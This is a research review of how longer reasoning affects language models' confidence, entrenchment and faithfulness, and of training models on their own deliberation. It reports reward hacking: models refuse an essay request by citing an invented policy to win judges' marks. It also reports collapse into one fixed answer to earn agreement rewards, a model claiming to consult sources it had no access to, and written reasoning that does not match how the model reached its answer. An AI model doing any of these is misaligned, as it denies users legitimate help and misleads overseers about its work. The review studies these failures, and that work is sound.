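Suppose a model estimates the chance that each of four projects will publish within two years. Its first beliefs are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and after reasoning they are 0.1, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.9. The changes are −0.1, +0.05, −0.05 and +0.1, which average zero. The numerator of M is (−0.1)(−0.3) + (0.05)(−0.1) + (−0.05)(0.1) + (0.1)(0.3) = 0.05, and the denominator is 0.2, so M is 0.25. M is positive because the model's moves away from 0.5 on the first and last projects outweigh its moves toward 0.5 on the middle two.

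He and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket. The value-laden questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In the paper-review task, the model read a paper's abstract, reviews and rebuttals and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept the paper. The table gives the scores for step-by-step reasoning with no special instructions.

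| Model | Forecasting | Value-laden questions | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Every score except GPT-4o's on forecasting differs reliably from zero. The scores look small because each covers a single step of reasoning. If M is 0.05 at every step and beliefs drift away from 0.5, a belief of 0.60 rises to about 0.66 after ten steps (0.5 + 0.1 × 1.05¹⁰).

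Entrenchment was stronger on value-laden questions than on forecasting for every model and every prompt. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, entrenched least overall. One model is weak evidence about trained reasoning, which He and colleagues say they did not study systematically.

Instructions changed the average score only slightly. Models averaged 0.072 when prompted to consider that they might be wrong, compared with 0.075 with no prompt. A prompt to argue only for their existing belief, which should have produced as much entrenchment as possible, raised the average only to 0.082, although its effect was clearer on forecasting. On paper review, three of the six models had negative scores with this prompt. Perhaps GPT-4o gave less weight to blatantly one-sided arguments, in which case the score reflects how the argument reads as well as how the model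 reasons.

On forecasting questions, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. The fitted Brier score was slightly better than 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and worse than 0.25 at 0.04. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25, so this relationship comes from forecasters with almost no skill, and it may not hold for the much better systems of 2026. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish the link for paper review.

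### Other explanations for a positive slope

GPT-4o was instructed to rate its own belief as an independent observer, first before reading any of the reasoning and then after each step. A rising probability may therefore mean that the reasoning persuaded GPT-4o, not that the reasoning model became more confident. Other judges largely agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.78 for three models and 0.72 and 0.88 for two people. But they followed the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't show that any of them measured the reasoning model's belief.

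The slope is also positive when reasoning corrects an underconfident first answer. Suppose a model first assigns a probability of 0.6 to events that happen 70% of the time and 0.4 to events that happen 30% of the time, and reasoning moves these to 0.7 and 0.3. Its Martingale Score is 1, which looks like extreme entrenchment, yet its expected Brier score improves from 0.22 to 0.21. He et al. found that beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth on average, so at least some of the reasoning behind the positive scores they measured was useful.

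Random error in the ratings has the opposite effect. If GPT-4o happens to rate the first belief too high, the change to the next rating will look too low, which tilts the line downward. Let V be the variance of the true first beliefs and U the variance of the rating error. If the errors in successive ratings are independent, a perfectly rational reasoner gets an average score of

−U/(V + U).

If the standard deviation is 0.25 for beliefs and 0.05 for rating errors, this bias is −0.038, about as large in magnitude as the average score of 0.037 that He and colleagues report for step-by-step forecasting, so the true entrenchment could be twice what they measured. Errors that GPT-4o carries over from one rating to the next would cancel in the subtraction and cause much less bias.

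Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, corrected for this error and found the reverse of entrenchment, with models changing their beliefs more than new results justified in all the tests. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose chemistry and biology experiments in ten batches and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. A judge read the models' reasoning and estimated how likely the models thought each option was to belong to the best combination. The first results moved these beliefs about three times as far as later ones.

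The two studies probably disagree because only the second gave models new measurements before asking them to update their beliefs. The first, by He and colleagues, says it looked only at how models deal with their own reasoning. A model may give too much weight to its first impression when it gets no new data, and too much weight to a few data points when it does. So if the foundation gives its judge records of five earlier lie detectors, the judge may treat those five as more typical than they are.

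Two other studies suggest that trained reasoning reduces bias towards existing beliefs. *DERELAB* (2026) gives models conclusions that hold by default and then exceptions that overturn them. Models were biased towards their earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task type, but switching on extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), models proposed tests to discover a hidden rule. Recent models with longer reasoning proposed more tests that could prove their guess wrong, and found the rule more often. The Qwen3-32B result is better evidence about the effect of thinking because it compares the same model with thinking on and off. Both tasks have definite answers and evidence that contradicts wrong beliefs, but the foundation's proposals may have neither.

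### When more reasoning makes a model too sure

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked six reasoning models and their closest non-reasoning counterparts to answer questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. They were often better calibrated even on trivia, where reasoning hardly changed the number of right answers.

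The clearest test used a single model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. When Yoon and colleagues prevented it from reasoning, its Brier score on one set of trivia questions was 0.206. With full reasoning, the score improved to 0.157, while accuracy rose only from 69.7% to 72.7%. On a harder set, the Brier score improved from 0.365 to 0.241. They also interrupted several models after each tenth of the chain and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Calibration improved steadily over the chain in models trained to reason, but not in ordinary models that wrote out their reasoning.

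Yoon and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 cut detours and rejected alternatives from the chains, leaving only what supported the final answer. Accuracy did not fall, but the Brier score worsened from 0.157 to 0.179 on the first set and from 0.241 to 0.320 on the second. The model was much too confident after reading a one-sided version of its own argument. Removing its explicit discussion of how confident it should be had a smaller effect. For the foundation, this suggests that a chain in which the model seriously considers the replication proposal is more useful than an equally long defence of the probe that ends with a paragraph about uncertainty.

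Other experiments found that longer reasoning made models' confidence less accurate. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared low, medium and high amounts of reasoning and found that models became more overconfident as they reasoned more, especially on questions they got wrong. The stronger effect on those questions could partly arise because extra reasoning corrects some errors, and the ones that remain may be the most convincing. Asking the models to go back over their reasoning and look for flaws improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

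In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) had models guess the hidden confidence labels on 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The reports' authors had labeled each statement with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence.

Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly without reasoning and 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens. Its accuracy fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the early rise could be chance. The model overestimated the experts' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% at 384 tokens. On a second set, where the labels rate the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as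 the model began to reason, and the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

Some of the damage may come from the token budget cutting the reasoning short. Another study of the same model, described below, found that the model often couldn't finish reasoning within a few hundred tokens. This would fit the poor accuracy at 768 tokens and the partial recovery beyond 8,192, but it wouldn't explain why a budget of 64 tokens did no harm.

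Gemini 2.5 Pro got 89.3% of the climate labels right with web search and 48.7% without it. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than depth of reasoning. The test exaggerates the difference because the IPCC prints each label in brackets at the end of its statement, so a search that finds the original sentence also finds the answer. The correct verdict on the foundation's two proposals can't be looked up.

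### Reconciling the results on confidence

These studies are easier to reconcile given what they compared. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared reasoning with no reasoning or with ordinary step-by-step answers, while Mei and colleagues started from a model that was already reasoning and made it reason more. When Yoon and colleagues forced their models to continue by adding "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve either. GPT-5.5's results in the news-forecasting simulation also show the largest gain at the start. A model may notice alternatives during a moderate amount of reasoning and then mostly repeat itself.

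The range of effort doesn't explain everything, because the overestimates on climate statements grew within the first few hundred tokens. But in that task, a model that rates a statement "very high" is estimating how sure a panel of scientists was, and that estimate could be quite uncertain. As the model reasons, it may recall more studies that support the statement and conclude that the panel must have been certain. To judge its own trivia answer, a model instead needs to assess how readily it produced the answer and whether another name fits as well.

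The foundation's model has to do both kinds of task. Judging how strong the evidence is that this lie detector will work resembles the climate task, and judging how likely its own verdict is to be right resembles the trivia task. More reasoning could make the model overrate the evidence for the lie detector even while it gets better at identifying which of its verdicts are less likely to be right.

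### Answers a model should have declined to give

Models can also respond to uncertainty by declining to answer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked 14 reasoning models factual questions without search. They told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". More reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy for most models. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort on questions that require several linked facts, but did not improve further at high effort.

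Wrong answers often became more common with more reasoning. On one benchmark, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points between low and high effort. At low effort, it had declined to answer 95% of the questions it newly got wrong. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but 93% of the errors it avoided became refusals rather than correct answers. In both cases, the extra reasoning mainly changed whether the model gave an answer.

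For example, one question asked when a researcher had received an honour. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered a few possibilities and gave up. At high effort, it suggested "maybe in 2005", then described checking the researcher's CV and a list on a website, though it had access to neither. It ended up "fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also report that wrong answers appear proportionally earlier in longer chains, which they take as a sign of confirmation bias. For gpt-oss-20b, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after about three times as many tokens. The text after it grew even more, and there the model often repeated the answer and invented details to support it.

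The study gives a formal reason why reasoning can't recover a fact that the model never learned. Let A be the right answer to a question c, p̂ the trained model and R the answer it gives after any amount of reasoning. Then

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If there are m equally likely answers, the chance of error is at least

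1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2)/log m.

For the day and month of an obscure person's birthday, m is 365. If the model has learned nothing about the birthday, its chance of error is at least 88% however long it reasons. Random guessing would be wrong more than 99% of the time. With two possible answers the bound drops to zero, so it sets no minimum error rate for a choice between two proposals. The derivation also assumes that nothing in the question helps to identify the answer, but the foundation's model can read both proposals, including the sentence about the single list.

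Reasoning is more useful when a model can look things up. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a search tool for questions that require finding obscure documents. More reasoning then raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

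When two proposals are nearly equal, the best verdict may be that the model can't tell which is better. Most of the tests of judges in earlier sections forced a choice, so they can't show whether longer reasoning makes a model less likely to give that verdict. The foundation could allow "no clear difference" as an answer and count how often the model gives it at each level of effort.

### Second thoughts in the written reasoning

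A model that is testing its first answer should sometimes change it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often eight reasoning models did so on five sets of mathematics problems. They compared each possible answer in a chain of reasoning with the next one. More than 90% of the reflections led back to the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

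Those percentages make reflection look less useful than it was. The models' first answers were often correct, and checking a correct answer should confirm it. Suppose 80% of first answers are right and reflection raises accuracy to 83%. Reflection has then removed 15% of the errors, which may justify the extra tokens. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is a worse sign because easy problems had the fewest errors to find.

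There are fewer ways to check a judgment about a research proposal than an answer in mathematics, so reflection might change even fewer of a model's verdicts on proposals. It could also change more of them for no good reason, since nothing stops a model from finding a new argument for the other side. Nobody seems to have counted either kind of change in chains of reasoning about open questions.

Counting changes of mind doesn't show whether they help. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, labelled habits such as planning, self-correction and expressing doubt in 15,282 chains from 15 small models. They compared models trained to reason at length with similar models without that training. They also calculated each habit's "lift", the accuracy of chains with the habit minus the accuracy of chains without it.

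The trained models corrected themselves in 21% to 55% of chains, compared with 3% to 15% for the other models. They also expressed doubt and tried alternatives much more often. None of these habits had a high lift. On text questions, the lift was 12 points for self-correction, 1 for trying alternatives and −14 for expressing doubt. The habits with the highest lift were ones that training hardly affected, such as matching confidence to the strength of the argument (80 points).

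That last figure is suspiciously large. Chains labelled as having well-matched confidence were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it labelled each chain. It would be hard to call a confident argument well supported while knowing its conclusion is false, so the label may reflect little more than whether the answer was right. Self-correction is easier to recognise without the answer, so the lower figures for it are more trustworthy.

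Self-correction may be useful even when its lift is low, because models make more mistakes on hard problems and so have more to correct. To allow for this, Nyandwi and colleagues collected eight attempts at each of 250 mathematics problems from one small reasoning model. Among attempts at the same problem, those with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often, while expressions of doubt made almost no difference. Among chains that contained an error, those with self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to reach the right answer.

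A foundation reading a long recommendation should therefore not be reassured by phrases such as "on the other hand" or "I may be wrong". It is a better sign when the model finds a specific error in its earlier argument and changes its estimate, at least on questions like these with known answers.

### Whether the text shows what drove the verdict

All these analyses of written chains assume the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this in DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained probes, small classifiers of the kind in the foundation's first proposal, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through a chain. They also stopped the chain at the same points and made the model answer immediately. Finally, they used another model to check whether the text so far showed that the first model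 had settled on an answer.

On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the final answer near the start, long before a reader could find it in the text, while the models kept writing as if they were still deciding. On difficult science questions, the three methods improved at roughly the same pace for DeepSeek R1, which suggests that the reasoning helped the model reach its answer. The gap between text and internal activity also shrank for gpt-oss-120b, but much less. Stopping once the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 80% on the general-knowledge questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

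Passages where a model backtracked or suddenly noticed something appeared almost entirely in chains where the probes also showed a large internal change. This suggests that these passages reflect real uncertainty, but Boppana and colleagues could not consistently show that the written and internal changes happened at the same point in the chain.

Early commitment could also inflate the Martingale Score. If a model has settled on "yes" before it starts writing, but its text begins by leaning slightly toward "yes" and becomes steadily firmer, GPT-4o would record growing confidence even though the written reasoning neither tested nor changed the model's belief.

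A model can also sincerely describe a method and then fail to carry it out. In Akke and colleagues' study, 92% of the reasoning chains mentioned exploring new options, but the models mostly picked experiments close to ones they had already seen. On two of three measures, how strongly a chain expressed the aim of exploring did not correlate with how much the model then explored. Akke and colleagues attribute this to a lack of ability, because the models' choices matched the stated aim more closely when earlier results were removed from the prompt. A model judging proposals might similarly write that it is giving novelty full weight and then rank them without doing so.

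The foundation could check its model's reasoning without access to the model's internal activity. It could stop the chain at several points and ask the model for the probability that the replication proposal is better. If the answer is 0.3 until the model mentions the single list of sentences and 0.8 just afterwards, the objection probably changed the verdict. For a stronger test, the foundation could delete the passage about the list and any later references to it, then let the model finish from there several times. If the model still recommends the replication proposal just as often, the objection did not decide the matter, even if it features prominently in the written recommendation.

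## Training studies: teaching a model from its own longer deliberation

To apply expert iteration to research judgment, a developer could collect thousands of pairs of proposals like the foundation's, have the model deliberate at length on each pair, and train it to give the resulting verdicts immediately. In the next round, the improved model would deliberate on new pairs.

### What each round needs

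A round of training helps only if long deliberation produces better judgments than the model's immediate answers and the model learns something that carries over to new pairs. If the model rejects the probe proposal because of the single list of sentences, it could learn to check where test data come from, or it could learn simply to favour replication projects. Both lessons fit the verdict on this pair, but the second would lead the model to misjudge bad replication projects.

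In the next round, deliberation has to catch mistakes that the improved model still makes. Once the model notices shared test data immediately, thinking longer doesn't help it catch that problem. In Go, search could keep finding new mistakes because the rules and final scores supplied corrections in every round.

### A loop built on votes

The effect of repeated training rounds is simple to calculate if the slow procedure is a majority vote of 11 independent verdicts on each question, training makes the model's single verdicts exactly as accurate as the majority was, and training on one question doesn't affect any other. The table shows this effect over two rounds for two kinds of question, in equal numbers.

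| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions that start at 60% | 60% | 75% | 97% |
| Accuracy on questions that start at 40% | 40% | 25% | 3% |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that two verdicts on one question agree | 52% | 63% | 94% |

Without an answer key, the developer can see only the bottom row. Average accuracy hasn't changed, but the bottom row looks like progress because the model hesitates and contradicts itself less.

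Whether the loop helps depends on the mix of questions. If accuracy had started at 60% on three quarters of them, average accuracy would have risen from 55% to 63% and then 73%. Further rounds would bring it close to 75%, the share of questions on which the majority answer was right at the start.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this kind of training for questions with two possible answers. They conclude that developers generally can't tell when the majority answer is wrong without outside information, because a wrong answer shared by nearly every sample looks just like a right one.

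Rewarding a model for less common answers doesn't solve this either. Hwang and Hwang (2026) proved in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that a bonus that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer among the samples but can't move it ahead of a more common wrong one. When they added a bonus for rare answers to training on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the model more often produced at least one right answer in 32 attempts, but its single answers became less accurate. The bonus is therefore useful mainly if something else can pick out the right answer.

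### Training on the majority verdict

In mathematics, real training on majority verdicts has done better than the example suggests. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave small models test problems without the answers. A model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the training treated the most common final answer as correct. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the solutions that ended in that answer, making such solutions more likely. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500.

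After training, the model's single answers were right more often than the original model's majority votes over 64 answers. With that many answers, bad luck in sampling can explain little of the difference, so training on some problems probably helped the model with others.

Some of what carried over may have been a habit of finishing answers within the token limit. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 36% of the medium-difficulty MATH-500 problems but only 26% of the easiest, on which it used an average of 2,339 of the 3,072 tokens allowed. After training, it solved 71% of the easiest problems, in 624 tokens on average. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones is probably better at mathematics than its score indicates. This explanation works less well for models already trained to reason, some of which also improved. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, for example,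 went from 51.7% to 69.2% on the 2024 AIME.

Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on the AIME, the majority label was right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were scattered over many numbers, so even when the label was wrong, most wrong answers didn't match it and correctly received no reward.

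This luck disappears when there are only two possible answers. If the majority wrongly prefers the probe proposal, training rewards every vote for the probe and none for the replication proposal. With a label accuracy of 37%, only 37% of the rewards would then be correct. The results on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fit this concern. Across the six models in the main comparison, accuracy changed by −1.4 to +4.9 points on GPQA, while it rose by 7 to 40 points on MATH-500. The models may also have lacked the scientific knowledge, which voting can't supply.

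### When agreement replaces accuracy

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward on larger sets of problems and tested the model on different problems. At its best, the training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On two of the three training sets, it matched the best result from training with the real answers.

On the third and hardest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with the real answers kept improving the model. As accuracy collapsed, agreement among the model's answers suddenly rose, because the model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which earns the full reward. A model judging research proposals could reach full agreement even more easily by always choosing whichever proposal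 comes first.

The damage can be harder to see. *Co-rewarding* (2025), another study of training without answer keys, describes models whose reasoning stayed mostly orderly while they inserted a consistent wrong answer at the end.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. They could avoid it by stopping training when accuracy peaked, and correct answers to 1% of the problems were enough to identify the peak. Taking the labels from the model as it was before training kept accuracy stable at a similar level. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, even when the researchers identified easy problems by how strongly the votes agreed.

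These remedies are weaker for open questions. Early stopping needs some known answers. Strong agreement among samples is a good sign in mathematics, but on research proposals it may only reflect a preference of the model that affects every sample, such as favoring tidy budgets.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared majority votes with other rewards that come from the model itself, such as its confidence. With every reward, accuracy rose and then fell. They explain this by showing theoretically that such rewards strengthen the model's initial preferences, which helps only where its confidence matches correctness. On small sets of problems, though, training did not collapse, and even incorrect majority votes improved reasoning, so some of the benefit must come from something other than correct labels, perhaps better habits of working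 through a solution.

### Training on what actually happened

Training on real outcomes can correct a wrong answer that all of a model's samples share. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 forecasting questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. One language model wrote the questions and another filtered them. More than 40% of the selected questions initially contained their answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse.

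The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. The score is the Brier skill score for a single guess, which is 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. The average score is again highest when q equals the true chance p of being right, and it is then p².

Under this score, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 points on average, hardly more than not guessing. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for every right answer, which raised the average score for the same guess to 0.0525. The model still scored best on average by stating its actual chance of being right, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

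On 302 later questions from different news outlets, the trained model scored better than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. It also gave the right answer more often than before training, though some larger models were more accurate.

Much of the improvement came from better probabilities. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 news questions, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 22.4% and the score from −0.009 to 0.086. Turning a wrong answer into a right one with the same stated probability q adds 2q, which is at most 2, so three more right answers in every 100 could add at most about 0.06 of the 0.095 gain in score. Since Chandak and colleagues did not train a version that answers immediately, their results don't show how much the reasoning contributed.

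After training on outcomes, the forecaster was 15% less inconsistent overall on one measure and 4% less on another. But its probabilities for an event and its opposite became less likely to add up to 1.

Training only on yes-or-no questions barely improved open-ended forecasts. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model with bad reasoning still gets a yes-or-no question right about half the time, so training often rewards that reasoning. Choosing between two proposals has the same problem, and a developer would probably need many outcomes to tell good arguments from those that led to the right answer by luck.

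### Written reasoning against a bare label

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tested whether a model learns more from outcomes if it also learns to write out its reasoning. They collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, which record how well methods perform on a benchmark. The model had to predict which idea scored higher under Wen and colleagues' strict two-order rule, so random guessing would score 25%.

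One version of Qwen3-8B learned to give only the label. Four others learned to reason before answering, through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions. Three of those four first learned to imitate examples of reasoning from either papers or GPT-5. The table shows accuracy on pairs similar to the training data, on newer pairs from other fields, and on pairs collected by Wen and colleagues.

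| Training | Written reasoning afterwards | Similar pairs | Other fields | Wen's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | none | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement only | missing or repetitive | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |
| Examples from papers, first method | coherent | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| Examples from papers, second method | short and superficial | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Examples from GPT-5 | coherent | 68.9% | 41.1% | 56.5% |

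The bare-label version scored clearly higher on similar pairs. The best reasoning version scored 3.4 points higher in other fields and 4.1 points higher on Wen's pairs. The lead in other fields could easily be chance, because that test has only 705 pairs and many of them share ideas.

The quality of the model's arguments is unlikely to explain either lead. The version that did best on both tests often gave superficial reasons, for example that one idea was "more recent" when neither description had a date. The label-only version also learned by imitation instead of reinforcement, and that difference may matter more than the written reasoning. Training a label-only version by reinforcement would help show which matters more.

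Imitating a stronger model's deliberation worked badly by itself. Mule and colleagues had GPT-5 reason at high effort about each of 2,125 pairs and kept its reasoning for the 1,369 it got right. Qwen3-8B scored 25.5% after training to imitate these examples, before any reinforcement learning, which is no better than guessing. It had far fewer examples than the label-only version, so the comparison isn't equal, but the result matches what Wen and colleagues found when they trained GPT-4.1 on its own successful reasoning.

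GPT-5's results also suggest how much a model could gain from one round of the loop. Raising its effort from low to high improved its accuracy on the similar pairs from 57.7% to 61.1%, so a low-effort GPT-5 that perfectly imitated its own high-effort verdicts would gain 3.4 points. Training on outcomes instead raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1%, although part of that gain came from no longer favouring one position, and its earlier training data may have included text about some of the papers.

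### A reasoning judge as the teacher

When there are no outcomes to check answers against, a developer can have a judge mark a model's answers and train the model to earn high marks. Liu and colleagues tested whether this training works better with a judge that reasons before marking than with one that marks immediately. They trained both kinds of judge to reproduce the marks, from 0 to 9, given by a gold-standard model, gpt-oss-120b, and trained the reasoning judges to imitate its written reasoning as well.

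The immediate and reasoning judges were about equally good at judging ordinary answers. Agreement with the gold standard, where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for an immediate judge with 14 billion parameters and 0.86 for a reasoning judge with 4 billion. But the results differed greatly when the judges were used to train other models. Models trained against immediate judges eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges while their gold-standard scores fell, and using larger judges only delayed this. Models trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges got high scores from both their judges and the gold standard, and their gold-standard scores rose steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

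The steep rise came from the trick of refusing requests by citing an invented policy. When one user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the trained model cited a rule against 350-word essays and added a line suggesting that its response had ended. The gold-standard model gave this response a 9. Liu and colleagues read 100 of the trained model's outputs and found the same strategy throughout. Changing the gold standard's instructions to target the trick did not stop it from working.

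Models earned even higher marks from the gold standard when the judges used to train them reasoned longer, and the longest-reasoning judges produced the highest marks. Judges' agreement with the gold standard was 0.80 when they used about 43 tokens, 0.86 at about 200 and 0.89 at about 982. Since the gold standard rewards useless refusals, these marks can't show that the models improved.

Reasoning probably made the judges imitate the gold standard more closely, including its weaknesses, so answers that fooled the judges also fooled the gold standard. Judges that learned to reason without imitating the gold standard's reasoning were much worse for training models, which supports this explanation. Models exploited them in the same way as they exploited the immediate judges.

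The developer's loop is less exposed to this danger while it trains only a judge, because the proposals don't change in response to the verdicts. The danger returns if the developer uses that judge to train a model that writes proposals, because that model could learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. More deliberation by the judge might not prevent this.

### Which signals add information

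A majority verdict adds no information about a question, because the developer calculates it from the model's own answers. Training on that verdict can still help the model use its existing knowledge, as the gains in mathematics show. Where the majority is wrong, training only makes the model give the wrong answer more consistently. Training on a separate judge's verdicts can give the model some of the judge's knowledge, along with its mistakes. Outcomes add information about the world, which can reveal errors that the model and its judges share.

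A single long deliberation is between a vote and an outcome. Through it, the model can work out consequences it hadn't before, but it can't discover that its taste in research is mistaken. None of these experiments trained a model to immediately give the verdicts it had reached through long deliberation on open questions, so the size of any gain is unknown.

Outside checks could make it safer to train a model on its own deliberation. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how checking solutions with a tool can overturn a popular wrong answer before training reinforces it. For research proposals, a person could check specific objections, and the developer could train only on verdicts that depend on objections the person confirmed.

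If the developer knows the outcomes for some of the pairs, it could also use them to decide which kinds of deliberation to train on. Suppose it sorts the changed verdicts by the reason the model gave. If 45 of the 60 changes that cited flawed test data were right, but only 25 of the 60 that cited the budget were, the developer could keep the test-data verdicts for training and discard the budget ones. This would work only if the stated reasons were what led the model to its verdicts.
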